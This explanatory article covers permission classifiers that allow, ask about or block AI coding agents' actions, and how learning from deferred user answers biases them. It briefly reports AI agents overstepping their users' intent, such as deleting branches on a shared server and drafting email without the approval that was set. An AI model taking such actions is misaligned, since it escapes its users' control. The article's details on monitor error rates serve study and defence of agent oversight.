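# Learning user preferences from deferred decisions: how feedback loops can make classifiers stricter

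## What a system learns when it asks its user to decide

Many automated classifiers decide the clear cases themselves, defer the doubtful ones to a person, and learn from the person's answers. Banks screen payments this way, and online platforms screen posts. A newer example is the permission classifier that checks an AI agent's actions before they happen. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or send messages for its user. The user's answers are useful training data because they come from the one person whose preferences count, but they cover only the cases that the system deferred under its own earlier rule. A classifier that keeps retraining on these answers can end up stricter or laxer than its user, even if the user's preferences never change.

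A software developer's coding agent might propose to install a package, delete a branch (a separate line of work in the project's history) or send a file to an outside service. For each proposal, the classifier chooses one of three outcomes. An *allow* lets the action run without asking the user. An *ask* pauses the agent until the user approves or rejects the action. A *block* refuses the action without asking the user.

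General rules can settle some cases. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, lists what the agent's classifier does by default: it allows the agent to install packages that the project already declares, and it blocks the agent from sending sensitive data to outside addresses. Other cases depend on what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If asked, the user could have quickly said which branches they meant.

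Developers also disagree about such actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 107 about permissions. Of the 107, 69.2% were less willing to permit file deletion than other requests, and 23.4% would never permit it; 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A single rule about deletion would therefore annoy some developers and alarm others, which is the argument for learning each user's preferences.

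Asking is common in practice. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, report that the Claude chatbot offers nearly the same three outcomes as settings: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Even under "Needs approval", they saw the chatbot create an email draft without a prompt, so a setting that is supposed to require approval can still allow some actions silently. Claude Code has since moved away from prompts, with Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announcing in August that a classifier would take over most approvals in new sessions on several of its plans.

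### What each decision leaves behind

A classifier learns from labels, which are the answers or results that show whether a decision was right. The three outcomes differ sharply in how often they produce a label.

| Decision | Example | Label it usually leaves | When a label appears anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The agent installs a package | None | Harm surfaces, or the user undoes the action |
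| Ask | The agent wants to delete a branch | The user's yes or no | (already present) |
| Block | The agent tries to send a file to an outside service | None | The user notices the block and overrides it |

The answers to asks go into the deferral log, the stored record of deferred cases and what the person decided.

An allowed action usually produces no feedback, either because it was harmless or because nobody has discovered the harm yet. If the agent deletes a branch that a colleague needed, for example, the loss may not be noticed for weeks, and someone then has to trace it back to that command.

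A user's silence after a block is at least as hard to interpret. In Claude Code, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually tries another approach. Anthropic explains that the user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list named "Recently blocked". A user who never opens that list may agree with the block or may be busy. Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

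The scarcity shows in Anthropic's test data. The company had 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees to measure how often its classifier stops harmless actions, but only 52 real cases of an agent overreaching. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Those are the label sources in the first two rows of the table, an answer to an ask and harm that surfaced after an allow.

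Even a user's answer is a weaker label than it looks. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, but in an Anthropic experiment that showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among their prompts, only 13.6% refused it. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so designers of learning systems should not treat it as a stable preference. A refusal is also ambiguous. A developer who refuses to let the agent delete a branch may object to that command, or to any clean-up of the shared server by any means.

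Michael and Roesner describe two proposed systems that treat each decision as though it held for all future circumstances. The systems update their policy from the user's yes or no, and the user can't prevent or reverse the update.

### Learning to defer, and what its training data contained

In rejection learning, an older approach to passing cases to a person, a model could decline to predict but incurred a fixed penalty each time. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the error the human decision-maker would make on that particular case, and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a melanoma detector that has low confidence on unpigmented tumours. If the doctor who would review them is even worse at spotting them, the model should predict despite its low confidence.

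In their formulation the loss on one case is

(1 − s) · ℓ(Y, model's prediction) + s · ℓ(Y, person's decision),

where s is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it predicts, Y is the true label, and ℓ measures the error. One simple version of the method gives each case a score and sets two thresholds. The model predicts "no" at the low end, predicts "yes" at the high end and passes in between, which is the shape of allow, ask and block.

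Madras and colleagues also prove that the new method reduces to rejection learning if the person's error is the same on every case, as when the person is never wrong. An attentive user comes close to never being wrong about what they want, but a tired user does not.

The training data in *Predict Responsibly* include the true label, Y, for every case, whether or not the model would have passed it. A permission system's deferral log has labels only for the cases the system passed to the user. A developer who trains on the log alone has no Y for the cases the system allowed silently or blocked, and so cannot compute the loss on them.

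### One-sided feedback

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) study the general form of this gap in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*. Feedback is one-sided when only one of the possible decisions produces a label. For example, a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Theorists also call this apple tasting, because the taster has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is rotten. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* studies a learner that gets labels only after it accepts. Jiang and colleagues show that a model in this position may collect too few examples of the kind it wrongly rejects, and may then never correct itself, no matter how much feedback it gets.

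A permission classifier has a similar gap. A lender gets a label when it approves a loan, whereas a permission system gets one when it asks the user, and usually gets none when it allows or blocks an action automatically. The automatically decided cases that get no label make up the system's unlabelled region. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, describes a similar gap for suggestions. The agent sees the user reject a bad suggestion, but when it stays silent, it cannot observe whether the user needed help.

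### Two errors with different prices

A *false block* stops something the user would accept, and a *false allow* lets through something the user would refuse. Anthropic measured similar errors, judging actions by danger and consent. Its full classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary tool calls and let through 17% of the 52 real overreaching actions. A faster first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, let through fewer overreaching actions (6.6%) but blocked far more ordinary calls (8.5%). Lowering one rate tends to raise the other, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give each error.

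A false allow usually does much more harm than a false block. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a false block leads to a single retry, while a false allow can permanently destroy work. Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar judgement in *Hedwig* about their coding agent, which learns from a developer's approvals and denials when to check in. They say an extra check-in takes two seconds of the developer's time, while a missed one can send an unreviewed change out to users.

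The system can decide whether to allow, block or ask by comparing the average loss from each. Let p be the probability that the user would refuse the action, and let F, B and A be the losses from a false allow, a false block and an interruption. If the user answers correctly, the average loss is pF for allowing, (1 − p)B for blocking and A for asking. With A = 1, B = 10 and F = 1,000, the policy with the lowest average loss allows an action only when p is below 0.1%, blocks it when p is above 90%, and asks in between. Because F is so high, the system rarely allows an action without asking.

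The harm done by a false block matters just as much for learning. If B is below A, so that a mistaken block does less harm than an interruption, asking is never better than blocking and the middle band disappears. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way, with the classifier allowing or blocking actions and the user deciding mainly as a fallback. This sensibly saves the user's attention, but it also removes most of the answers from which a system could learn that user's preferences. The arithmetic leaves out this benefit of asking, but Tang and colleagues include it by valuing a question at the expected improvement in later decisions minus the burden on the user.

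False blocks also do harm when they accumulate, because users who find a system too strict can stop using it and lose its protection. Before changing the default, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Drift and justified tightening

Conservative drift is a rising share of asks or blocks on the same cases while the user's preferences and the real risk stay the same. Permissive drift is a rising share of silent allows under the same conditions. Both definitions hold the cases fixed because the number of prompts in daily use also depends on the user's work. A developer who moves from writing tests to releasing software will see more prompts from an unchanged classifier.

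A team can measure this drift by running each new version of the classifier on a fixed set of proposed actions, stored with everything the classifier would see. If the first version asks about or blocks 40 of 200 actions and a later one 60, the share has risen from 20% to 30%. Tang and colleagues recommend versioned test sets like this for any agent that keeps adapting. The team should count asks and blocks separately, because when a case moves from ask to block, the combined share stays the same but the user no longer labels the case. It should also count errors, because a classifier that started out too lax may improve by becoming stricter. Drift is harmful when it adds false blocks and needless asks.

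*Hedwig* includes a small comparison on fixed cases. Shukla and colleagues trained the agent on invented developer histories, then ran it through the same two programming tasks, which had 11 write operations in all. It checked in six times after training on a cautious developer's history and four times after training on a permissive developer's. This difference is adaptation, because the two histories represented different preferences. Evidence of drift would require comparing the agent's behavior at two points in time with one developer whose preferences had not changed.

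Tightening is justified when a user's preferences or the risks have really changed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so it is reasonable for a classifier to ask more often after such a user starts using it at work. One interviewee had grown more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. Risk can also change, such as when a test database starts to hold customer records. Developers also tighten rules by hand. From version 2.1.257, Anthropic's classifier blocks requests for the credentials that a cloud machine holds for itself. On a fixed set, that change would appear as a jump at a known version number that no user's answers had caused.

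The team can tell drift from a change of mind by asking the user about some of the fixed cases again. If the user now refuses branch deletions that they used to accept, the stricter rule reflects their new preference. If neither the user's answers nor the risk has changed, something in the learning process made the rule stricter.

Fraud screening and content moderation have the same structure, but different labels are missing. A bank does not find out whether a payment it declined was honest, though it often receives complaints about fraud it let through. A platform may learn that it removed a post by mistake only if the author appeals. In all three settings, the question is whether learning from the available labels makes the system stricter or more lenient, and what determines which. For a permission classifier, much depends on how its designers treat silence. If they count every allowed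 action that draws no objection as a success, the training data increasingly favors allowing more. If they train only on the cases deferred to the user, they use doubtful cases to represent all the others, and a user who refuses many of those can look far stricter than they are.

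## How permission systems turn approvals and refusals into a rule

A system that learns permissions from its user has to turn answers about individual actions into a rule for actions the user has never seen. Most designs do this in a loop. The system describes the proposed action as a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the user would approve. It compares the score with its cut-offs to decide whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user. If it asks, it uses the answer to adjust how it calculates the score, so it applies a slightly different rule to the next action.

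### What one refusal changes

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models that can do this. Each feature xᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the estimated probability of approval is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Let y be 1 if the user says yes and 0 if the user says no. After the answer, each weight changes by

η · (y − p) · xᵢ,

where η sets the size of the step and x₀ is always 1. An answer that the model expected barely moves the weights, and a surprising one moves them a lot.

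In an invented example, a coding agent tries to delete a branch on a shared server. The baseline weight w₀ is 1.0, and deleting something and touching the shared server each have a weight of −0.5, so z is 0 and p is 0.50. The user refuses. With η at 0.4, all three weights fall by 0.2, and the same request would now score 0.35. Deleting a branch on the user's own machine depends on the baseline and deletion weights, so its score also falls, from 0.62 to 0.52. If the system allows anything above 0.60, local deletions that used to run silently now trigger a question, although the user has said nothing about them.

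The cut-off in this example stayed fixed while the scores fell below it, which looks to the user like a stricter threshold. If the user approves the local deletion when asked, its two weights rise by 0.19 each and its score rises back to 0.62. That correction requires a prompt, which the user would not have received if the score had dropped into a band where the system blocks the action.

A decision about one action has to affect how the system treats some others, because otherwise the user would have to rule on every command separately. How widely a refusal applies depends on which features the designer chose. A model with no feature for the shared server could not tell the two deletions apart.

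The loop is older than AI agents. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014) describes a learner that requests a demonstration from a human teacher whenever it is not confident about which action to choose. Each demonstration raises the learner's confidence in similar situations, until it can do the whole task without help. Designers of permission systems likewise hope their systems will ask many questions at first and few later.

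### Predicting a phone user's answers

Smartphones had this problem before agents did, because apps request location, contacts and messages far more often than anyone could answer. Android and iOS settled on asking the user the first time an app wants a type of data, then applying that answer to every later request by the same app for that type of data.

Two studies from 2017 tested whether a classifier could do better. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues analysed data from 131 people who carried modified Android phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone picked a request that an app had just made and asked whether the owner would have allowed it. The phone was more likely to pick frequent kinds of request, and it asked at most three times about any one combination of app, data type and visibility on the screen. The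 prompt made clear that the answer would not affect the app.

Participants wanted to block 60% of the 4,224 requests they were shown. Asking on first use would have matched about 84% of their answers. The older Android rule, which granted everything at installation, would have matched 25%.

The researchers then trained a support vector machine, a model that finds a boundary between two groups of examples. Its features included the type of data, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible and how often the user had refused similar requests before. This refusal history made the largest difference, raising median accuracy from about 84% to 92%. In another version, the researchers also used answers from the other 130 users and prompted the new user once about each new combination. This version reached 96.8% after 12 prompts, about as many as asking on first use would need.

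That average covers two different groups. About half of the participants allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and asking on first use already matched 93% of their answers. The rest varied their answers with the circumstances, and asking on first use matched only 64% of them. The classifier cut the error rate for this second group by 43%, which left roughly one prediction in five wrong. For ten participants, the model stayed unsure about some requests even after 12 questions. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest prompting such people less and accepting lower accuracy, since more questions may not help.

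The phone chose its questions by frequency, regardless of what a classifier would have predicted, so the training data included answers to requests that a confident model would have decided by itself. A working permission system would lack those answers. The researchers also trained on equal numbers of yes and no answers to keep the high refusal rate from biasing the model. Of the 92% version's errors, 54% wrongly allowed a request and 46% wrongly denied one. A simulated model that updated after each answer reached 93.8% on the last fifth of the data, but the answers arrived in the same order whatever it predicted, so the simulation tested learning over time without the feedback loop.

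In the other study, *SmarPer* by Olejnik, Dacosta and colleagues, participants' answers took effect. The study collected 8,521 decisions from 41 people who used the system for at least ten days. Participants allowed the request in 42% of decisions, denied it in 31% and obfuscated the data in 27%, for example by giving an app their approximate location. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, which scored every request on a scale from −1 (allow) through 0 (obfuscate) to +1 (deny), with cut-offs at −0.5 and 0.5.

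These personal models predicted about 80% of decisions correctly. Fixed settings that the same people had chosen for each app and data type matched only 61% of decisions, and a single model trained on everyone's data did worse than most of the personal ones. Serious mistakes were rare. The personal models allowed a request the user would have denied in 0.6% of cases, and denied one the user would have allowed in 0.8%. Most errors involved the middle option.

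SmarPer made no automatic decisions during the study. Olejnik and colleagues expected that once it began deciding for users, the model would receive fewer user decisions to learn from, even though it needed as many as possible to improve.

### Starting with little or no history

An AI agent makes the shortage of answers worse, because it can request kinds of data that no earlier user has allowed or refused. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. In each scenario, participants decided whether the assistant could share an item, such as a passport number, with a tool, such as a travel-booking service. They could answer "always" or "never", or they could answer yes or no and ask to be asked again next time.

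The researchers combined two ways of predicting people's answers. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, read a description of the person together with their past decisions. Collaborative filtering, a technique common in product recommendations, predicted a person's decisions from those of people who had answered similarly. The combined system gave the language model the filter's most confident predictions as extra examples. It reached 85.1% accuracy, slightly more than the language model alone (84.4%) or the filter alone (83.3%).

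The person's own history mattered much more. Adding their decisions from one to four earlier queries raised accuracy from 66.9% to 77.7%. People had said yes in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a rule that always shared the data would have been right 69% of the time. Without the history, knowing someone's age, education, experience with AI and views on privacy was therefore less useful for overall accuracy than assuming they would agree.

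Without history, the system would have withheld about a third of the data that people were willing to share and shared 31% of what they wanted to withhold. With the full history, both figures fell to about 15%. Wu and colleagues could raise accuracy to 94.4% by accepting only confident predictions, but these covered about a quarter of the cases, so the user would have had to decide the rest.

Real use would probably be harder than this test. The researchers kept only the "always" and "never" answers, which participants gave, on average, to fewer than half of the requests. They left out the requests where people wanted to be asked again, and many of the requests that a permission system asks users about are of this kind.

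The system also had trouble with preferences that vary by subject. One participant mostly shared data about travel, health and the smart home but refused in finance, shopping and social life. The system predicted this person's answers with 49% accuracy. The researchers suspect that it applied habits from the subjects that dominated the history to the others, much as the refusal in the branch example spread to local deletions.

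Other work confirms that a profile is a poor substitute for a person's past decisions. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine language models could predict the responses of 1,000 people from five privacy studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues, without access to anyone's past decisions. Given a person's experience with AI and general privacy attitudes, the best model matched 40.4% of responses. Most responses were on four- or five-point scales, so this figure cannot be compared with accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Describing the person improved average accuracy by only about three percentage points. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict. Flemings and Annavaram suggest that the models associated this experience with willingness to share, when these users may be more restrictive.

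A user's past decisions can also change which mistakes a model makes. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 169 people judge nine versions of each disclosure, ranging from vague and anonymous to detailed and named. Twelve language models then predicted the answers. Examples from six earlier scenarios improved accuracy by up to 11.41 percentage points, and the best model reached about 72%. For most models, however, the rates of wrongly predicted yeses and wrongly predicted noes shifted unevenly, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved both evenly. A system can therefore predict its user's answers more accurately while leaning further towards sharing or withholding, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

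Guo and colleagues also varied how much information about each past decision they gave the models. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, did no better with only a list of yeses and noes than with no history. They improved when the history included what each answer was about. This is a reason for a permission system to store the full context of each question in the deferral log along with the answer.

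### Updating after every decision

Most commercial agents offer users less than this. Michael and Roesner found that the main alternative to constant permission requests was a model's own judgement, which users could not always control. Hedwig, a research prototype by Shukla and colleagues, instead adjusts a separate classifier to each developer as they work.

The classifier is an online logistic regression, so it updates its weights after every decision, as in the branch example. It uses 13 features of the proposed action, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security-related files, whether earlier changes failed their tests, and how confident the agent is. Hedwig stores separate weights for each project.

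A new developer has no history, so the researchers first train the classifier on synthetic examples based on their own assumptions about risk. This warm start gives Hedwig a reasonable rule on the first day. The developer's first answers then correct the researchers' rule.

The features include counts of earlier approvals and denials of similar actions. A refusal can therefore affect later scores both by changing the weights and by raising the count of denials. In an example from Shukla and colleagues, three denials on a file that defines an API, the interface through which other programs use the code, lead Hedwig to examine such changes more closely. Five approvals on a file of helper functions have the opposite effect, which carries over to later sessions.

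Hedwig sorts actions into three bands:

- Above 0.90, the action runs silently and appears only in the summary at the end of the session.
- Between 0.20 and 0.90, the action runs, and Hedwig flags it for the developer to inspect afterwards.
- Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks the developer.

Only hard rules that the developer states in advance, such as a ban on writing to the production settings, block an action without asking. Hedwig therefore asks about the actions it rates as least acceptable, where many other systems would block them. If it has become too strict about something, the developer's approval can correct it. If it has become too lenient, the mistake is harder to correct, because actions in the upper two bands run without an answer from the developer. Hedwig can still learn from such mistakes if the developer later corrects the work or a test fails.

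The small test described earlier used two personas, one cautious and one permissive, each with an invented history of 20 decisions. The researchers replayed each history three times. The cautious persona refused every change to APIs, data models and settings, and approved everything else. The permissive persona approved 19 of the 20 actions.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which of the test's 11 operations each persona would have wanted to review. It chose four for the cautious persona and none for the permissive one. The researchers ran the same tasks with Claude Code, giving it each persona's preferences as written instructions.

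| System and persona | Check-ins | Recall: needed check-ins that happened | Precision: check-ins that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Code, cautious | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | None needed | 0% |
| Claude Code, permissive | 0 | None needed | No check-ins |

Hedwig caught everything the cautious persona cared about but asked two extra questions. All four questions it asked the permissive persona were unnecessary. Shukla and colleagues explain that this was deliberate, because Hedwig still checks the first read of a file and any change to an API even for trusted developers. These checks limit how far approvals can loosen the system.

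The test is too small to show how well Hedwig would suit a real developer. Each condition ran once, no developer took part, and a different judge might have chosen other operations. Claude Code also started without the 60 training steps that Hedwig had received. The difference between Hedwig's two personas came from both the regression and a fixed rule that relaxed some checks when the approval rate was at least 90%.

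In a separate exercise, the published weight on risky types of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious persona and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one. According to Shukla and colleagues, a rise pushes towards automatic approval, which would mean that risky changes became easier to approve for the persona that kept refusing them. But elsewhere they interpret a rise in the same weight as a penalty, so they may have described its direction wrongly. With so few examples and such closely related features, a single weight can also move in an unexpected direction while the overall score changes as expected. Developers can inspect Hedwig's weights but may not be able to tell from them whether it has become stricter. Comparing its decisions on a fixed set of cases would be more reliable. If developers dislike what they find, they can withdraw the trust that Hedwig has built up on one topic without erasing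 the rest.

### Estimating the user's tolerance for risk

Hedwig's score does not show how much evidence it is based on. A score of 0.5 could mean that the developer approves such actions half the time, or that the system has hardly seen any. In *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, Ou (2026) proposes a permission system, or gateway, that estimates both the user's tolerance and its own uncertainty.

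The gateway assumes that the user has a hidden tolerance f(x) for each action x in its context. The tolerance determines the chance of approval through what statisticians call a probit link:

P(approve x) = Φ(f(x)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A tolerance of 0 gives a 50% chance of approval, +1 gives 84% and −1 gives 16%.

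The gateway cannot observe f directly, so it estimates f from the user's answers with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical method that infers an unknown function from scattered observations and states how uncertain it is at each point. A formula called a kernel determines how much an answer about one action counts as evidence about another:

k(x, x′) = k_tool · k_context · k_time.

A decision about one action is strong evidence about another only if the two involve similar tools in similar contexts at nearby times. For example, permission to write a file in one folder makes the gateway more likely to allow writing in a related folder, and a refusal to delete a database table makes it less likely to allow a command that would empty one. A tool with no history starts in the ask band.

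The last factor lets old answers fade:

k_time = exp(−|t − t′| / λ).

If λ is 200 decisions, an answer from 200 decisions ago has about 37% as much influence on the kernel as a new one. Ou gives older answers less weight because supervisors often begin cautiously and relax as they gain trust.

For a new action, the Gaussian process gives an average estimate μ of the tolerance and a variance σ², which measures uncertainty. The estimated probability of approval is then approximately

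p̂ = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)).

The gateway allows the action if p̂ is above an upper threshold, blocks it if p̂ is below a lower one, and otherwise asks the user. Suppose that μ is 1 and the upper threshold is 0.80. If σ² is 0, p̂ is 0.84 and the action runs. If σ² is 3, p̂ falls to 0.69 and the gateway asks, even though μ, its best estimate of the user's preference, is the same. As answers accumulate, σ² shrinks and the gateway should ask about fewer actions.

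### Testing the gateway on a simulated supervisor

Ou tested the gateway on a simulated supervisor, knowing of no public dataset that followed one supervisor's decisions as their tolerance changed. The simulated answers followed the probit formula above, so the test favoured the model by meeting one of its main assumptions. The supervisor's trust grew over time and abruptly reset at decision 750. A separate veto applied to irreversible actions on sensitive targets while trust was low. The gateway had no direct access to the changes in trust or the veto and had to infer both from the answers.

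The simulation combined 18 tools, eight levels of sensitivity and seven kinds of task. Ou averaged the results of six runs of 1,500 decisions each. The gateway learned during the first 560 decisions. During the next 490, Ou set the two thresholds once, under a strict cap on false allows. The thresholds stayed fixed for the last 450 decisions while the gateway continued to learn. For comparison, Ou ran a simpler learner that treated each tool independently.

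| | Gateway, decisions 560–1,050 | Independent learner, decisions 560–1,050 | Gateway, last 450 | Independent learner, last 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided without asking | 68.4% | 100% | 64.4% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy of those decisions | 97.3% | 68.8% | 99.7% | 70.5% |
| False-allow rate | 2.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The independent learner allowed few actions that it should have blocked, yet it was wrong about 30% of the time, so nearly all of its errors must have been false blocks. The cap on false allows probably contributed, since a learner with little evidence about each tool can meet the cap by blocking. The gateway had a similar false-allow rate but made far fewer mistakes, because an answer about one tool also informed its estimates for similar ones. In one check, Ou withheld all questions about writing files to a test folder, and the gateway still decided correctly 98.7% of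 the time, compared with 66.7% for the independent learner.

The gateway interrupted the supervisor less often than a system that always asks, but more often than Ou's target of 10–15% of actions. Ou reports that it asked the supervisor about 32% of actions in the middle phase and 36% in the last, but also gives a total of 508 questions for the 940 decisions in those two phases, which would be 54%. These figures conflict, so it is unclear how much the gateway reduced interruptions. The gateway was also underconfident about actions unlike those it had seen, which would tend to make it ask about more of them.

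### Why asking only in doubtful cases did not help

The gateway refers doubtful actions, those in its "ask band", to the user. This protects the user and gives the gateway answers to learn from. Ou tested the learning separately by comparing questions from the ask band with the same number of questions about randomly chosen actions. Accuracy near the boundary between allowing and blocking was 76.5% with the ask band and 78.4% with random questions.

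The sudden reset of trust might have explained this, so Ou repeated the comparison over five runs with and without it. The ask band reached 75.8% and random questions 76.2% with the reset, compared with 80.6% and 83.9% without it. The differences were small and varied between runs, so they do not show that random questions are better, but they are evidence against the assumption that a system learns fastest by asking where it is most unsure, even when the user's preferences stay the same.

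Ou attributes the result to actions for which the gateway's estimate has become confident. These actions leave the ask band, so the gateway stops asking the user about them and gets no new answers. If the estimate was wrong, or the user's tolerance has since changed, the log contains no evidence of the error. This is a known problem in other systems that ask only about uncertain cases when one answer is much more common than the other.

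The time factor in the kernel should help in principle. As old answers fade, σ² grows again and the estimate returns towards its starting value, at which the gateway asks the user about an unfamiliar action. How soon this happens depends on λ. With a long λ, the gateway can act on an outdated estimate for hundreds of decisions, while with a short λ it also discards answers that are still correct and has to ask again. Ou notes that the time factor reduces the weight of old evidence but does not generate new questions, and leaves a better rule for choosing questions to future work.

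## Why the record of deferred decisions is a biased sample

Any system that learns from its own deferrals, like Ou's gateway, gets few labels for the cases it classifies with high confidence, because the labels come from the user and the system rarely sends the user those cases.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general form of the problem using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if a judge released them. Judges try to release the people who will come back, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample of everyone arrested. Medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 1983 analysis of it. If doctors confirm a disease only in patients they refer for a definitive examination,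 estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy based on those patients can be misleading.

A deferral log can be biased in either direction. If the system's scores are reasonably accurate, the deferred actions are riskier on average than the ones it allowed without asking and safer than the ones it blocked.

### Two refusal rates

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions. 900 are routine, such as running tests, and the user would refuse 0.5% of them. The other 100 are sensitive, such as deleting shared branches, and the user would refuse 20% of them. The system allows the routine actions without asking and defers only the sensitive ones to the user.

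The log then holds 100 answers, 20 of them refusals, for a refusal rate of 20%. Across all 1,000 actions, the user would refuse 24.5 on average (4.5 routine and 20 sensitive), or 2.45%. Every answer in the log is correct, but a log of 10,000 answers collected the same way would still have a refusal rate of about 20%.

The system needs to know

P(refuse | x),

the probability that the user would refuse an action with recorded features x. The log gives

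P(refuse | x, deferred),

the same probability among the actions that the system chose to defer. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, draw this distinction for models trained on the outcomes of human decisions. Such a model does not estimate how likely an outcome is in general. It estimates how likely the outcome is among cases where a person had already predicted it.

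The two probabilities are equal if, once x is known, learning that the system deferred the action gives no further information about the user's answer. Statisticians then call the labels "missing at random", and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) applies the term to selective labels when the selection depends only on observed features. In the example, the whole gap between 20% and 2.45% arises because x leaves out whether an action is sensitive. If x includes that feature, the log gives the right rate for sensitive actions, because the system deferred all of them.

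The agreement no longer holds if the classifier uses information missing from the log. Suppose the classifier reads the whole conversation but the log stores only the command. Of 100 branch deletions, 20 follow a message in which the user asked the agent to be careful with the shared server. The user would refuse half of those 20 and 5% of the other 80, or 14 in all. If the classifier defers only the 20, the log contains 10 refusals out of 20 deletions. A model trained on the log would estimate a 50% refusal rate for branch deletions, when the true rate is 14%.

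Missing information is a serious problem in the bail data, because judges see defendants in person and may react to things that no database records. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) estimated what jailed defendants would have done from the behaviour of similar defendants whom judges had released. They call the assumption behind this estimate strong, though their results were qualitatively similar even when they assumed that unrecorded factors mattered a great deal. A permission system is easier to study in this respect, because software makes the deferral decision and a developer can store everything the classifier received.

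### Actions the system never defers

Even a complete log contains no user answers about the 900 routine actions, because none of them were deferred. The refusal rate among deferred routine actions is therefore undefined.

To estimate the refusal rate for every kind of action from the log alone, a developer needs a second condition, called overlap or positivity:

P(deferred | x) > 0 for every x that can occur.

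This probability is the action's propensity, the chance that the system makes the decision that produces a label for it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates by assuming both conditions, with a strict version of overlap.

A permission classifier with fixed thresholds meets the first condition if it decides from recorded features alone, because x then fully explains each deferral. It fails the second because it never defers actions outside the ask band, so their propensity is zero. Reweighting the log, a standard correction for biased samples, cannot fix this. It gives more weight to labeled cases that were unlikely to get a label, and the log has no labeled cases from outside the band.

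De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels. People always decide the easiest cases the same way, so those cases never produce a label. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, and no amount of data from released defendants would show how such a defendant would behave if released.

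A model will still produce a score for an action it has no data on. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that learning without overlap typically requires strong assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationship. Suppose the logistic regression from the branch example has a baseline weight that applies to every action and a second weight that applies only to sensitive ones. Because the log contains only sensitive actions, it determines the sum of the two weights (about 1.39, which corresponds to 80% approval) but not how the sum divides between them.

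| Baseline weight | Sensitivity weight | Predicted refusals, sensitive | Predicted refusals, routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 20% | 33% |
| 1.39 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5.29 | −3.91 | 20% | 0.5% |

All three models fit the log equally well. A system that starts with both weights at zero and updates them after each answer ends up with weights near those in the first row, because every logged action changes both weights by the same amount. It would predict that the user refuses routine actions more often than sensitive ones. A developer could start the weights near those in the third row, much as Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig a warm start, but the estimate for routine actions would then come from the developer's assumptions rather than the user.

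*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that one round of retraining on accepted cases alone can move a model as far as its parameter range allows from the model it would learn with every label. The proof can be read as a lending example in which all applicants would repay, but 10% belong to one group and 90% to another. The model has a single parameter, and raising it increases the small group's score and lowers the large group's. If the parameter starts just above zero, the lender accepts only the small group. Everyone in that group repays, so retraining raises the parameter to its upper limit, and the model rates the other 90% as even worse risks than before. With outcomes for everyone, retraining would have set the parameter to zero, and the lender would have accepted all applicants. The model is artificially crude, but the applicants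 never change, so the error cannot come from changes in their behaviour.

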